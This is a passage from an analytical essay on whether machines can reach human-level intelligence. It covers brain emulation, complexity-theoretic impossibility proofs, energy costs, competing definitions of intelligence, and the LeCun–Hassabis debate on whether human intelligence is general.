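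Chalmers also disputes Searle's conclusion about the mind. He holds that a system with the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also understand and be conscious. Block's machine is not a counterexample, because its internal structure is a list.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield goes further than Searle or Block. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), she denies both that the brain is a machine and that people could emulate it. She regards the gradual replacement of neurons as logically coherent but meaningless in reality, and thinks that AI would lack understanding. Chalmers answers that his argument never equated intelligence with information processing. If someone equates intelligence with understanding instead, the argument will support human-level understanding in machines. This reply seems too quick for someone who thinks that understanding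 requires living tissue, but it does put the burden on Greenfield to say which physical property of the tissue an engineer could never reproduce.

### A proof about learning from human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that human-level AI cannot, in practice, be built by training a machine on examples of what people do. The paper does not dispute that human-level AI is possible in principle, because it accepts that cognition is a form of computation. But it claims to prove that finding the right program from such examples is *intractable*, meaning that the number of steps any method needs grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem.

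The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations paired with human behaviours. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ contains those that a person might display in situation *s*. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

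Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above chance. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her probability of success must be above a similar minimum.

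This is a very low bar. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things in each situation, a random choice is humanlike 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², her program would need to be humanlike only 1.01% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues also give her perfect data, any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, whose data are messy.

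The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives samples that each pair a string of digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. The person is told that either some short, efficient program predicts the single digit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Anyone could feed it the samples as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh samples. That program would do better than chance if a perfect program existed, and could not otherwise. Repeating this a few times would quickly solve the problem. But Perfect-vs-Chance is known to be intractable, so the fast method cannot exist.

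Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to real-world complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They say any AI that engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until somebody tests it rigorously. They also argue that building the mind's abilities one at a time would not help, because if engineers could make the pieces and put them together quickly, that would be a fast solution to the whole problem, and no fast solution exists.

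### What the proof assumes

The most serious objection to the proof comes from Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof *D* can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unrelated to people. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution. Guerzhoy points out that this was already well known, and that it doesn't establish whether a fast method can learn the distribution of human behaviour.

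He illustrates the mistake with image recognition. The mathematics would be the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. The same reasoning would even "prove" that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Like photographs, human behaviour has a great deal of structure. People playing chess obey the rules, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. A learning method whose built-in assumptions, or *inductive biases*, suit that structure might succeed where a method for arbitrary data would fail.

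To repair the proof, someone would have to define humanlike behaviour precisely enough to reason about it, then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They might look for a subset of human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as enciphering messages with a secret key. Nobody could learn to predict the enciphered messages without the key, but Guerzhoy doubts that failing at this would be an interesting limit on AI. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Children are some evidence that it is, because they start with the biases that evolution gave them and come to behave like the people around them within a couple of decades.

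Another weakness lies in the theorem that the hardness comes from, in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). In the cases where a perfect program exists, the data follow a very simple rule, in which the answer is 1 if an odd number of certain input digits are 1. Hirahara remarks that a standard method for solving linear equations easily finds a rule that fits. The only hard part is telling whether a *short enough* program could express such a rule. The limit *K* is therefore essential to the proof, and an engineer with somewhat more memory would have no trouble with Hirahara's examples. Other results suggest that learning can be hard even without a tight limit on length, but Hirahara notes that these rely on extra assumptions, such as those behind cryptography.

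Hirahara's theorem is an NP-hardness result. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable if some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, even one that uses random numbers. Most computer scientists believe such problems exist, though nobody has proved it.

Hirahara's theorem does not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This stronger conjecture said that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Hirahara's theorem and whatever follows from it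 still stand, because 3-SAT may still have no algorithm that counts as fast. A quicker way to solve 3-SAT also does not give Dr. Ingenia a fast method for learning human behaviour.

Losing the hypothesis does weaken the step from "intractable" to "astronomical". Researchers could have used the hypothesis to derive a minimum growth rate for Hirahara's problem from that of 3-SAT. Without it, NP-hardness implies only that the number of steps eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*, which can happen quite slowly. A problem that takes 2 to the power √*n* steps is intractable by definition, yet at *n* = 1,000 it takes about three billion steps, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. A problem that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰¹. Nobody has shown that learning human behaviour is like the milder case, but the theorem alone doesn't rule that out.

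Even a repaired proof would be about resemblance to people rather than ability. A chess program that plays moves no human would think of does badly by Dr. Ingenia's standard, as does a calculator that never makes a mistake. Many of the systems that worry or excite people would be human-level without being human-like, though van Rooij and colleagues treat the two terms as interchangeable. The proof would also not apply to brain emulation, because a brain scan provides information about the mechanism that samples of behaviour leave out.

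### Can anyone model a system as complex as the brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue more sweepingly in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that a computer could run. Complex systems constantly exchange energy with their surroundings and change how they behave, so data about their past may be a poor guide to their future, however much of it someone collects. If this is right, the second premise of the emulation argument is false, and machine learning won't produce human-level intelligence either. Awret reports that Plotnitsky reached a similar conclusion from physics, denying that a computer can simulate microphysical processes to any desired precision.

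An emulation doesn't have to predict in detail what a particular brain will do next, which Landgrebe and Smith are right to say nobody will manage. Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks because small errors grow, yet a simulation that runs for a year still produces plausible storms and cold fronts. An emulated brain would soon diverge from the original, just as the original would have behaved differently after a small change in circumstances, but it could still be as good at algebra. The same reply applies to Plotnitsky's point. A brain keeps working through small changes in temperature and a good deal of random noise, so a simulation that got the microphysics slightly wrong would not necessarily do any worse.

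Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, observes that engineers often train models on data from sources more complex than any distribution a computer could calculate. In his account, the models use only computable distributions and handle the complexity through probability. A language model, for instance, can write well by assigning probabilities to the possible next words, without working out which one a writer will choose. This is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, who argued in particular that machines would not master human language, which comes from the sort of system they say nobody can model.

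### Practical medium dependence

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks the debate about what is possible in principle has become empty. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she says the important question is whether people could in practice reproduce a brain's abilities in another material. She calls a system *practically medium independent* if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people could implement in a fundamentally different material with the resources they can reasonably expect to have. For a brain, the description has to account only for cognitive abilities.

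The two conditions are hard to meet together, because a richer description takes more computation to run. An ordinary computer meets both, since a description in ones and zeros leaves out nothing that matters to what it does. Chirimuuta thinks the brain does not meet both. Artificial neural networks are practical to run, but they track little more than the brain's electrical signals and miss many of its abilities. A description of every molecule might capture all of those abilities, but nobody could run it. She emphasises chemical signalling, because each neuron carries a set of chemical sensors and she sees no efficient way to reproduce their interactions except with the original chemistry.

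Her main argument is about efficiency, and she begins by asking how someone might send signals with one arm. A digital code could use two positions, up and down, which gives one bit. But an arm can point at any angle. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, each position carries four bits, though the observer will misread more of them. The richer code sends more information with the same arm because it uses the arm's ability to point at many angles, so it would be hard to transfer to a candle.

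The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Chirimuuta argues that evolution was therefore under pressure to get as much signalling as possible out of the brain's cells, including their chemistry. In a practically medium-independent brain, most of the physical details would be irrelevant to thinking and so wasted, and she argues that evolution would have selected against such waste. She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible, and that the only realistic way to build it is through synthetic biology, a route far beyond current techniques.

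The philosopher Zoe Drayson has defended the traditional view against arguments like this. She grants that the properties of neural tissue affect how neurons process information, but holds that a computation is still a formal process that other materials could implement. Chirimuuta has a good reply, which is that even if the brain does implement a formal system, running that system on another material would still take resources.

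The weaker part of Chirimuuta's argument is the step from how the brain works to what a substitute would require. She makes a plausible case that brains use their chemistry to think, but it doesn't follow that a chip has to simulate the chemistry to get the same result. The fruit-fly model replaces all the chemistry of a synapse with a single number that fades over five milliseconds, which was good enough for some of the fly's reflexes, though not for walking. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can leave out. She cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

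The pressure to save energy also applied to animals that had to find their own food. It helps to explain why brains are as they are, but an engineer with a power station can build a chip that uses energy less efficiently than a brain. The important question is how much less efficient the chip would have to be.

### What the energy would cost

Paul Thagard made the argument from energy in a 2022 paper, *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*. As Chirimuuta summarises it, human thought may be a kind of computation that could in theory be carried out in other materials, but doing so might take so much energy that it would be impossible in practice.

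Chirimuuta quotes an estimate by Sharna Jamadar and colleagues (2025) that the brain uses about 17 watts, compared with about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is nearly 120,000 times as much. At these rates, the cluster uses as much energy in an hour and a half as a brain uses in its first twenty years, about 3 megawatt-hours. The gap in efficiency is smaller than these figures suggest, because a cluster, unlike a brain, can do thousands of jobs at once.

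A fairer comparison would be with the power needed to run one emulated brain. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used heavily since 2022, draws up to 700 watts, or as much as about 40 brains, and some of its successors draw more than 1,000. At its rated peak it performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, which comes to roughly 10¹¹ operations for each joule of energy. Combining that with the estimates of computing power in the last section gives the following figures, with electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour:

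| What the copy tracks | Power for one brain in real time | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 watts | a tenth of a cent or less |
| Single neurons, simplest model | about 1 kilowatt | about 10 cents |
| Single neurons, Hodgkin-Huxley | about 1 megawatt | about $100 |
| Neurons in many compartments | 1 to 10 gigawatts | $100,000 to $1 million |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out cooling and assume that the chips always run at full speed. The figure for the most detailed model may be too optimistic even without those omissions, judging by the simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku. If that simulation used the machine's full rated speed, a version scaled up to a human brain would need about 10²³ operations per second. Running it on H100 chips would take about a terawatt, nearly a third of the electricity the world generates.

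"Costs more" therefore covers a very wide range. An emulation that drew a megawatt would use about 60,000 times as much power as a brain, but at $100 an hour it would cost less than many lawyers. The largest AI data centres that companies are now building draw about a gigawatt, so an emulation that needed that much would be possible, but far too expensive to use in place of one ordinary worker. One that needed a terawatt is out of reach for now, though more efficient chips or more power stations could change that. A simulation that tracked individual molecules would need far more power.

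Chirimuuta acknowledges this gap in her argument. She considers a substitute for neurons unrealistic if it would need a data centre the size of a continent, but she does not estimate what a substitute would need. She leaves it to later work to determine whether the obstacle is the energy available with current technology or a need for resources on a cosmic scale. Only the second would justify the claim that silicon cannot match the brain. She sets aside speculation about future inventions, whereas Chalmers allows centuries for them, so both could be right.

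Her conclusion also covers only human-like AGI, by which she means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates whatever algorithms the brain uses. She allows that artificial neural networks may come to have, or may already have, "an alien form of information processing" that people might want to call intelligence. Such a machine wouldn't have to simulate a neuron's chemistry, just as a pocket calculator doesn't have to simulate it to add two numbers.

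## How intelligence is defined, and whether human intelligence is general

If machines process information in an alien way, as Chirimuuta allows they might, people will disagree about whether to call it intelligence, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman reported in 1986 that two dozen prominent colleagues had each defined it somewhat differently.

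Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, review many such definitions, several of which have clear problems. Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to think abstractly, but this leaves abstract thinking undefined. V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition was "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and Legg and Hutter ask whether that would make a library intelligent. Herbert Woodrow preferred "the capacity to acquire capacity". By that definition, a young child may be more intelligent than her parents because she learns faster, even though she makes reasoning errors they would avoid.

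In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. This works fairly well for people because a person, unlike a computer program, can't be just a collection of tricks for answering test questions. Legg and Hutter point out that a program made of separate algorithms for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else.

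Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, doubt that any definition of intelligence could be neutral. They argue that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. People who value different abilities will therefore disagree about what counts as intelligence, even if they agree on every fact about a machine. That seems right, but some definitions are still better than others, because a definition can be too vague to apply or can imply that a library is more intelligent than a dog.

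### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

Legg and Hutter summarize the definitions they collected in one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then express this mathematically, with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to discover which actions bring rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

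In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The agent's *universal intelligence* is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

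Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, understood as a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
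- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on some chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its program. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would be marked wrong.

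A toy calculation with two environments shows how the weights work. In the first, a light alternates between red and green, and the agent earns reward by predicting the next colour. The second is chess. Suppose the shortest programs that produce these environments are 3 and 10 bits long (real ones would be far longer). One agent, a chess program, wins every game but guesses the colours at random. The other, a simple learner, soon predicts the colours correctly but loses every game.

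| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating light | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.063 | 0.113 |

The learner scores higher, even though it is unimpressive to watch. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue misses the simplest regularities outside chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, would get the highest possible score. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score. They describe the brain as "quite specialised" for handling information from the human senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might outscore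 it.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing agents on randomly generated programs. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

A deeper problem is that the ranking depends on the choice of reference machine. A machine with chess built in as a basic instruction could specify the game in very few bits. If chess took 3 bits on that machine and the light took 10, the chess program would score 0.125 and the learner less than 0.001, so the ranking would reverse. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer can run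 scores almost at the top of the scale on some reference machine. Using the measure therefore requires an independent reason to prefer one machine over another, and no one has found a fully satisfying reason.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Without that justification, the formula is one of many possible weighted averages.

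### Chollet's efficiency at learning

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to judging machines by their skills at all. A developer can make a machine as skilled as she likes at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and could presumably have learned many other things instead. A chess program's skill, however, might be evidence only of its programmers' intelligence.

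He therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. His full formula has several weights, but at its core is a fraction, averaged over the tasks in some chosen scope:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose two systems each start with 100 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at an equally unfamiliar game, but one needs 100 units of experience and the other needs 10,000. The measure divides by the sum of priors and experience, which is 200 for the first system and 10,100 for the second. The first is therefore about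 50 times as intelligent by this measure, even though both play equally well.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, and memorising old ones helps little with new ones.

A definition this strict can be too narrow in practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared language models' ARC scores with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, and found that users did not necessarily prefer the models with higher ARC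 scores. This is limited evidence against Chollet, since people might well prefer a knowledgeable assistant to one that learns fast, but it shows that efficient learning is only part of what most people want from an intelligent machine. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker likes the definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. Most people would count a skilled surgeon's judgement in the operating theatre as intelligence, even if she had stopped learning new techniques.

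Legg and Hutter reject hardware efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Chollet's formula concerns a different kind of efficiency, which is how well a system uses experience. Legg and Hutter's measure partly accounts for this, because an agent that takes a long time to work out its environment misses rewards in the meantime.

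### Paid work as the yardstick

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's game with an employment test, which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested a test in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

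These definitions avoid arguments about the nature of intelligence, and employers have strong reasons to find out whether a machine can do a job. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the definitions also rest on a judgement about what matters. A nanny's care for children counts as economically valuable work, but a parent's unpaid care for the same children does not. Another problem with Suleyman and Bhaskar's test is that a narrow program for trading shares might pass it.

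The price of work also changes once machines can do it. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, but people were no longer paid for this work after machines took it over. If an AI company automated much of today's work, most of the work people were still paid for might be work its machines did badly. OpenAI's definition would be stable only if it fixed the list of jobs at a particular date, which it does not do.

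### Two axes and three criteria

Goldfeder, Wyder, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wrote the paper on specialisation introduced earlier. They sort definitions by whether an AI has to *do* tasks as soon as it meets them or may *learn* to do them, and by which tasks count. Those tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They put Legg and Hutter's definition under "anything" and read it as emphasising ability over adaptability. That reading is questionable, because an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment can earn a high score only by adapting to it. Nilsson's test concerns doing important tasks that humans can do, while Chollet's definition concerns learning.

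The second axis is how much each task should count. Dhar and colleagues define a system's generality as its average performance across tasks drawn from a probability distribution *Q*. On this view, Legg and Hutter's *Q* favours simple environments, while a *Q* for OpenAI's definition would favour tasks that earn money. Two people who agree about how well a machine does every task can still disagree about how general it is if they choose different distributions.

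Goldfeder and colleagues also propose that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. A definition is feasible if someone could in theory build a system that meets it. To be consistent, a definition of *general* intelligence must describe something that really is general. A definition is assessable if there is a clear way to measure progress.

They judge Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. But the definition provides a scale for comparing agents, and one agent can have higher universal intelligence than another even if it is far from AIXI. The measure easily passes the test of consistency, since it covers every environment that a computer can simulate. Its weakness is in assessment, because even an approximate score depends on the choice of reference machine.

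Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's definition twice in their table of failed definitions. Under OpenAI's name, they reject it because nobody could assess performance on an ever-growing set of tasks. Under the names of Morris and colleagues, they reject the same sentence as inconsistent because paid work is only a subset of tasks. The first objection is too strong, since an evaluator could sample jobs, much as statisticians survey a sample of households to estimate unemployment. The second depends on the meaning of "general". In ordinary English the word means broad, so a general store need not sell everything, and OpenAI's definition is broad.

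Assessability is a fair requirement for any definition meant to guide research. The other two criteria, consistency and feasibility, are harder to defend together. If "general" has to mean "covering everything", a definition that covers less is inconsistent, and one that covers everything is infeasible. No definition of general intelligence could then meet both criteria, so the failures in the table follow from how Goldfeder and colleagues use the word "general".

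Their proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, drops the word "general". It describes a system that could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn tasks beyond human reach that have *utility*. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns. They leave utility undefined and say that its exact definition hardly affects their argument, but it does affect the measurement. An evaluator has to choose which tasks to time, and a system might learn protein chemistry in an hour but take a year to learn to fold shirts.

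### LeCun against Hassabis

In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". He was blunter on a podcast in December 2025, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), where he said that there was no such thing as general intelligence and that people's sense of being general was "simply an illusion". His main example was chess. "We suck at it," he said, because playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the memory to do this (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

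Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he held that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". On the chess example, he found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

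Goldfeder and colleagues replied in February 2026 that they had not confused the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete (able to compute whatever a Turing machine can), but argue that it would not matter if they were, because finite time, memory and attention limit people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

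Hassabis's standard is easy to meet. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computer program one step at a time, and so can a 1980s home computer if someone keeps supplying it with blank disks. But at one step per second, the person would need more than 30 years to get through a billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. Hassabis also claims that brains could *learn* to solve the problem, which is much harder than following a program somebody else has written, and Turing-completeness alone does not establish that they could.

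Hassabis's standard is easy to meet, but no finite system could meet the one in the reply, because every finite system, including a person or the most capable machine anyone will ever build, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Failing to meet that standard therefore doesn't show that human intelligence is *unusually* narrow.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides invoke the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved it for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready extended it to optimisation in 1997. In the version for learning, all learning methods do equally well at predicting answers they have not yet seen, when results are averaged over all possible problems and each problem counts equally.

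Suppose, for example, that two switches control a lamp, and each switch can be up or down. The switches have four settings, and the lamp can be on or off at each, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible ways to wire it. A learner tries three of the settings and has to predict the fourth. Two of the 16 wirings will fit what it saw, one with the lamp on at the fourth setting and one with it off. If those two are equally likely, even a brilliant learner will be right only half the time, the same as a coin toss.

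With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible wirings. Ten switches have 1,024 settings and 2¹⁰²⁴ wirings, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A learner that has tried 1,000 settings has 24 left, and about 16.8 million wirings fit everything it has seen. For each remaining setting, half of those wirings turn the lamp on and half turn it off, so the learner will get 12 of the 24 right on average, however it reasons.

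The theorem therefore rules out a method that learns better than all others on every possible problem. Learning requires an inductive bias of the kind Guerzhoy discusses, and a bias that helps with some problems must hurt with others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that general learning has no meaning without a specified distribution of tasks. This is a good reason to ask anyone who calls a system general which tasks they mean.

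But the theorem does not show that people are specialists. Averaged equally over all possible problems, a person does no better than a coin toss, and neither does anything else. If that proved that human intelligence wasn't general, it would also prove that people learn no better than coins do, which is false. The theorem also allows a single machine to beat people at everything people do, because those tasks are a tiny and very unrepresentative selection of all possible problems. Legg and Hutter make a similar reply to critics who say that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Their measure doesn't weight all environments equally, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They accept that someone might prove a different limit on agents that a computer can run, but they knew of no such result when they wrote.

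Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will outperform it. This argument is separate from the theorem, and it works only if the tasks have nothing in common. The carrying procedure that adds 47 and 38 also adds every other pair of whole numbers, so a child who learns it doesn't have to divide her effort among infinitely many sums. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share a structure and can do harm when they conflict. How much real tasks share has to be determined by experiment because it can't be derived from the theorem.

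They also argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, because a specialist would do each job better unless the combined system developed specialised parts of its own. Some current models do send different inputs to different parts of the network. But a system that uses different parts to fold proteins and laundry is still one system. If intelligence is a matter of behaviour, that system counts as more general than either specialist.

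### Whether the number of possible functions matters

Goldfeder and colleagues get their "sliver" by counting possible functions. They write that the space of these functions is "unimaginably vast" and that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of it. With ten switches and a lamp, this claim is less impressive than it seems from the number of possible wirings, 2¹⁰²⁴. A list of 1,024 zeros and ones, one for each setting of the switches, fully describes any one wiring. The list fits on a sheet of paper, and anyone holding it could tell whether the lamp will be on.

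The numbers become an obstacle with slightly larger problems. A ten-by-ten picture of black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A rule that sorts them into two groups could require a list of that length, which nobody could store. A memory of 10¹⁶ bits, more than a petabyte, could represent at most 2 to the power 10¹⁶ of the possible rules. Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction of all rules this covers, which is a decimal point followed by about 4 × 10²⁹ zeros before the first nonzero digit.

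Nearly all of those rules are useless. For a typical one, changing a single square changes the answer about half the time. The rules people care about are rarely like that. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when there is a speck of dust on it. A better mind couldn't learn a list of 10³⁰ arbitrary answers any more than a person can, because the list has no pattern to find.

Goldblum and colleagues develop this point in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Data drawn at random from all the possibilities are almost never compressible. For instance, fewer than one in a million strings of 1,024 bits have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Yet the paper found that real datasets compress a great deal, and that a neural network trained on such data can serve as the compressed description. Neural networks also favour simple patterns,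 and language models built like GPT do so even before training. This bias partly matches the simplicity of real data, so one learner can do well in many fields for the same reason that Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts much of this but asks what the data are simple *relative to*, and why, since simplicity depends on the language of description. This is the problem of the reference machine again. A preference for simplicity has worked so far, but that is evidence about the future only for someone who already trusts that kind of inference. The paper answers that although nobody can guarantee that a universal method of prediction will be accurate, its theorem guarantees that no realistic alternative will do substantially better. This does not solve the philosophical problem of induction, but people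 and machines face that problem equally, so it gives no reason to think either is less general than the other.

LeCun's chess example is a better argument than the count of functions, because chess has plenty of structure. The rules fit on a page, programs exploit patterns that grandmasters miss, and no person has reached the programs' level, even with extensive training. Goldfeder and colleagues mention other structured tasks that an unaided human brain does badly, such as echolocation and statistical inference with very many variables.

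Hassabis's examples show that people can adapt well to some tasks they did not evolve to handle, since nothing in a hunter-gatherer's life required calculus or aircraft design. People have also built machines to do much of what their brains cannot do well, including playing chess. Whether that counts as human ability depends on whether we are testing a brain alone or a person with tools and colleagues, and LeCun and Hassabis seem to have different tests in mind.

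Human intelligence is general in the ordinary sense of the word. People can solve a very wide range of structured problems, including many that are new to the species, though on some they fall well short of what is possible. A machine could match human intelligence without being universal. LeCun dismissed predictions of AGI within a year or two as "complete delusion", but his chess example is evidence against the view that human ability is a natural ceiling. He attributes people's weakness at chess to a shortage of working memory, which engineers can add to a computer much more easily than to a brain.

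## The case that intelligence is a bundle of faculties, and what follows for machines

LeCun says people are bad at chess because they lack working memory. He is treating the mind as a set of parts, each of which can be strong or weak separately. Psychologists call such a part a *faculty*, a mental ability, such as memory, perception or planning, that can be tested apart from the others. If intelligence is only a collection of faculties, a machine can reach the human level one faculty at a time, and may far exceed people in most of them before it catches up in the last.

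### Faculties, modules and agents

In the early nineteenth century, the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and claimed he could judge their size by feeling the skull. That method doesn't work, but he had a good argument for separate faculties. Some people remember music superbly and faces badly, which would be strange if a single faculty of memory served every subject.

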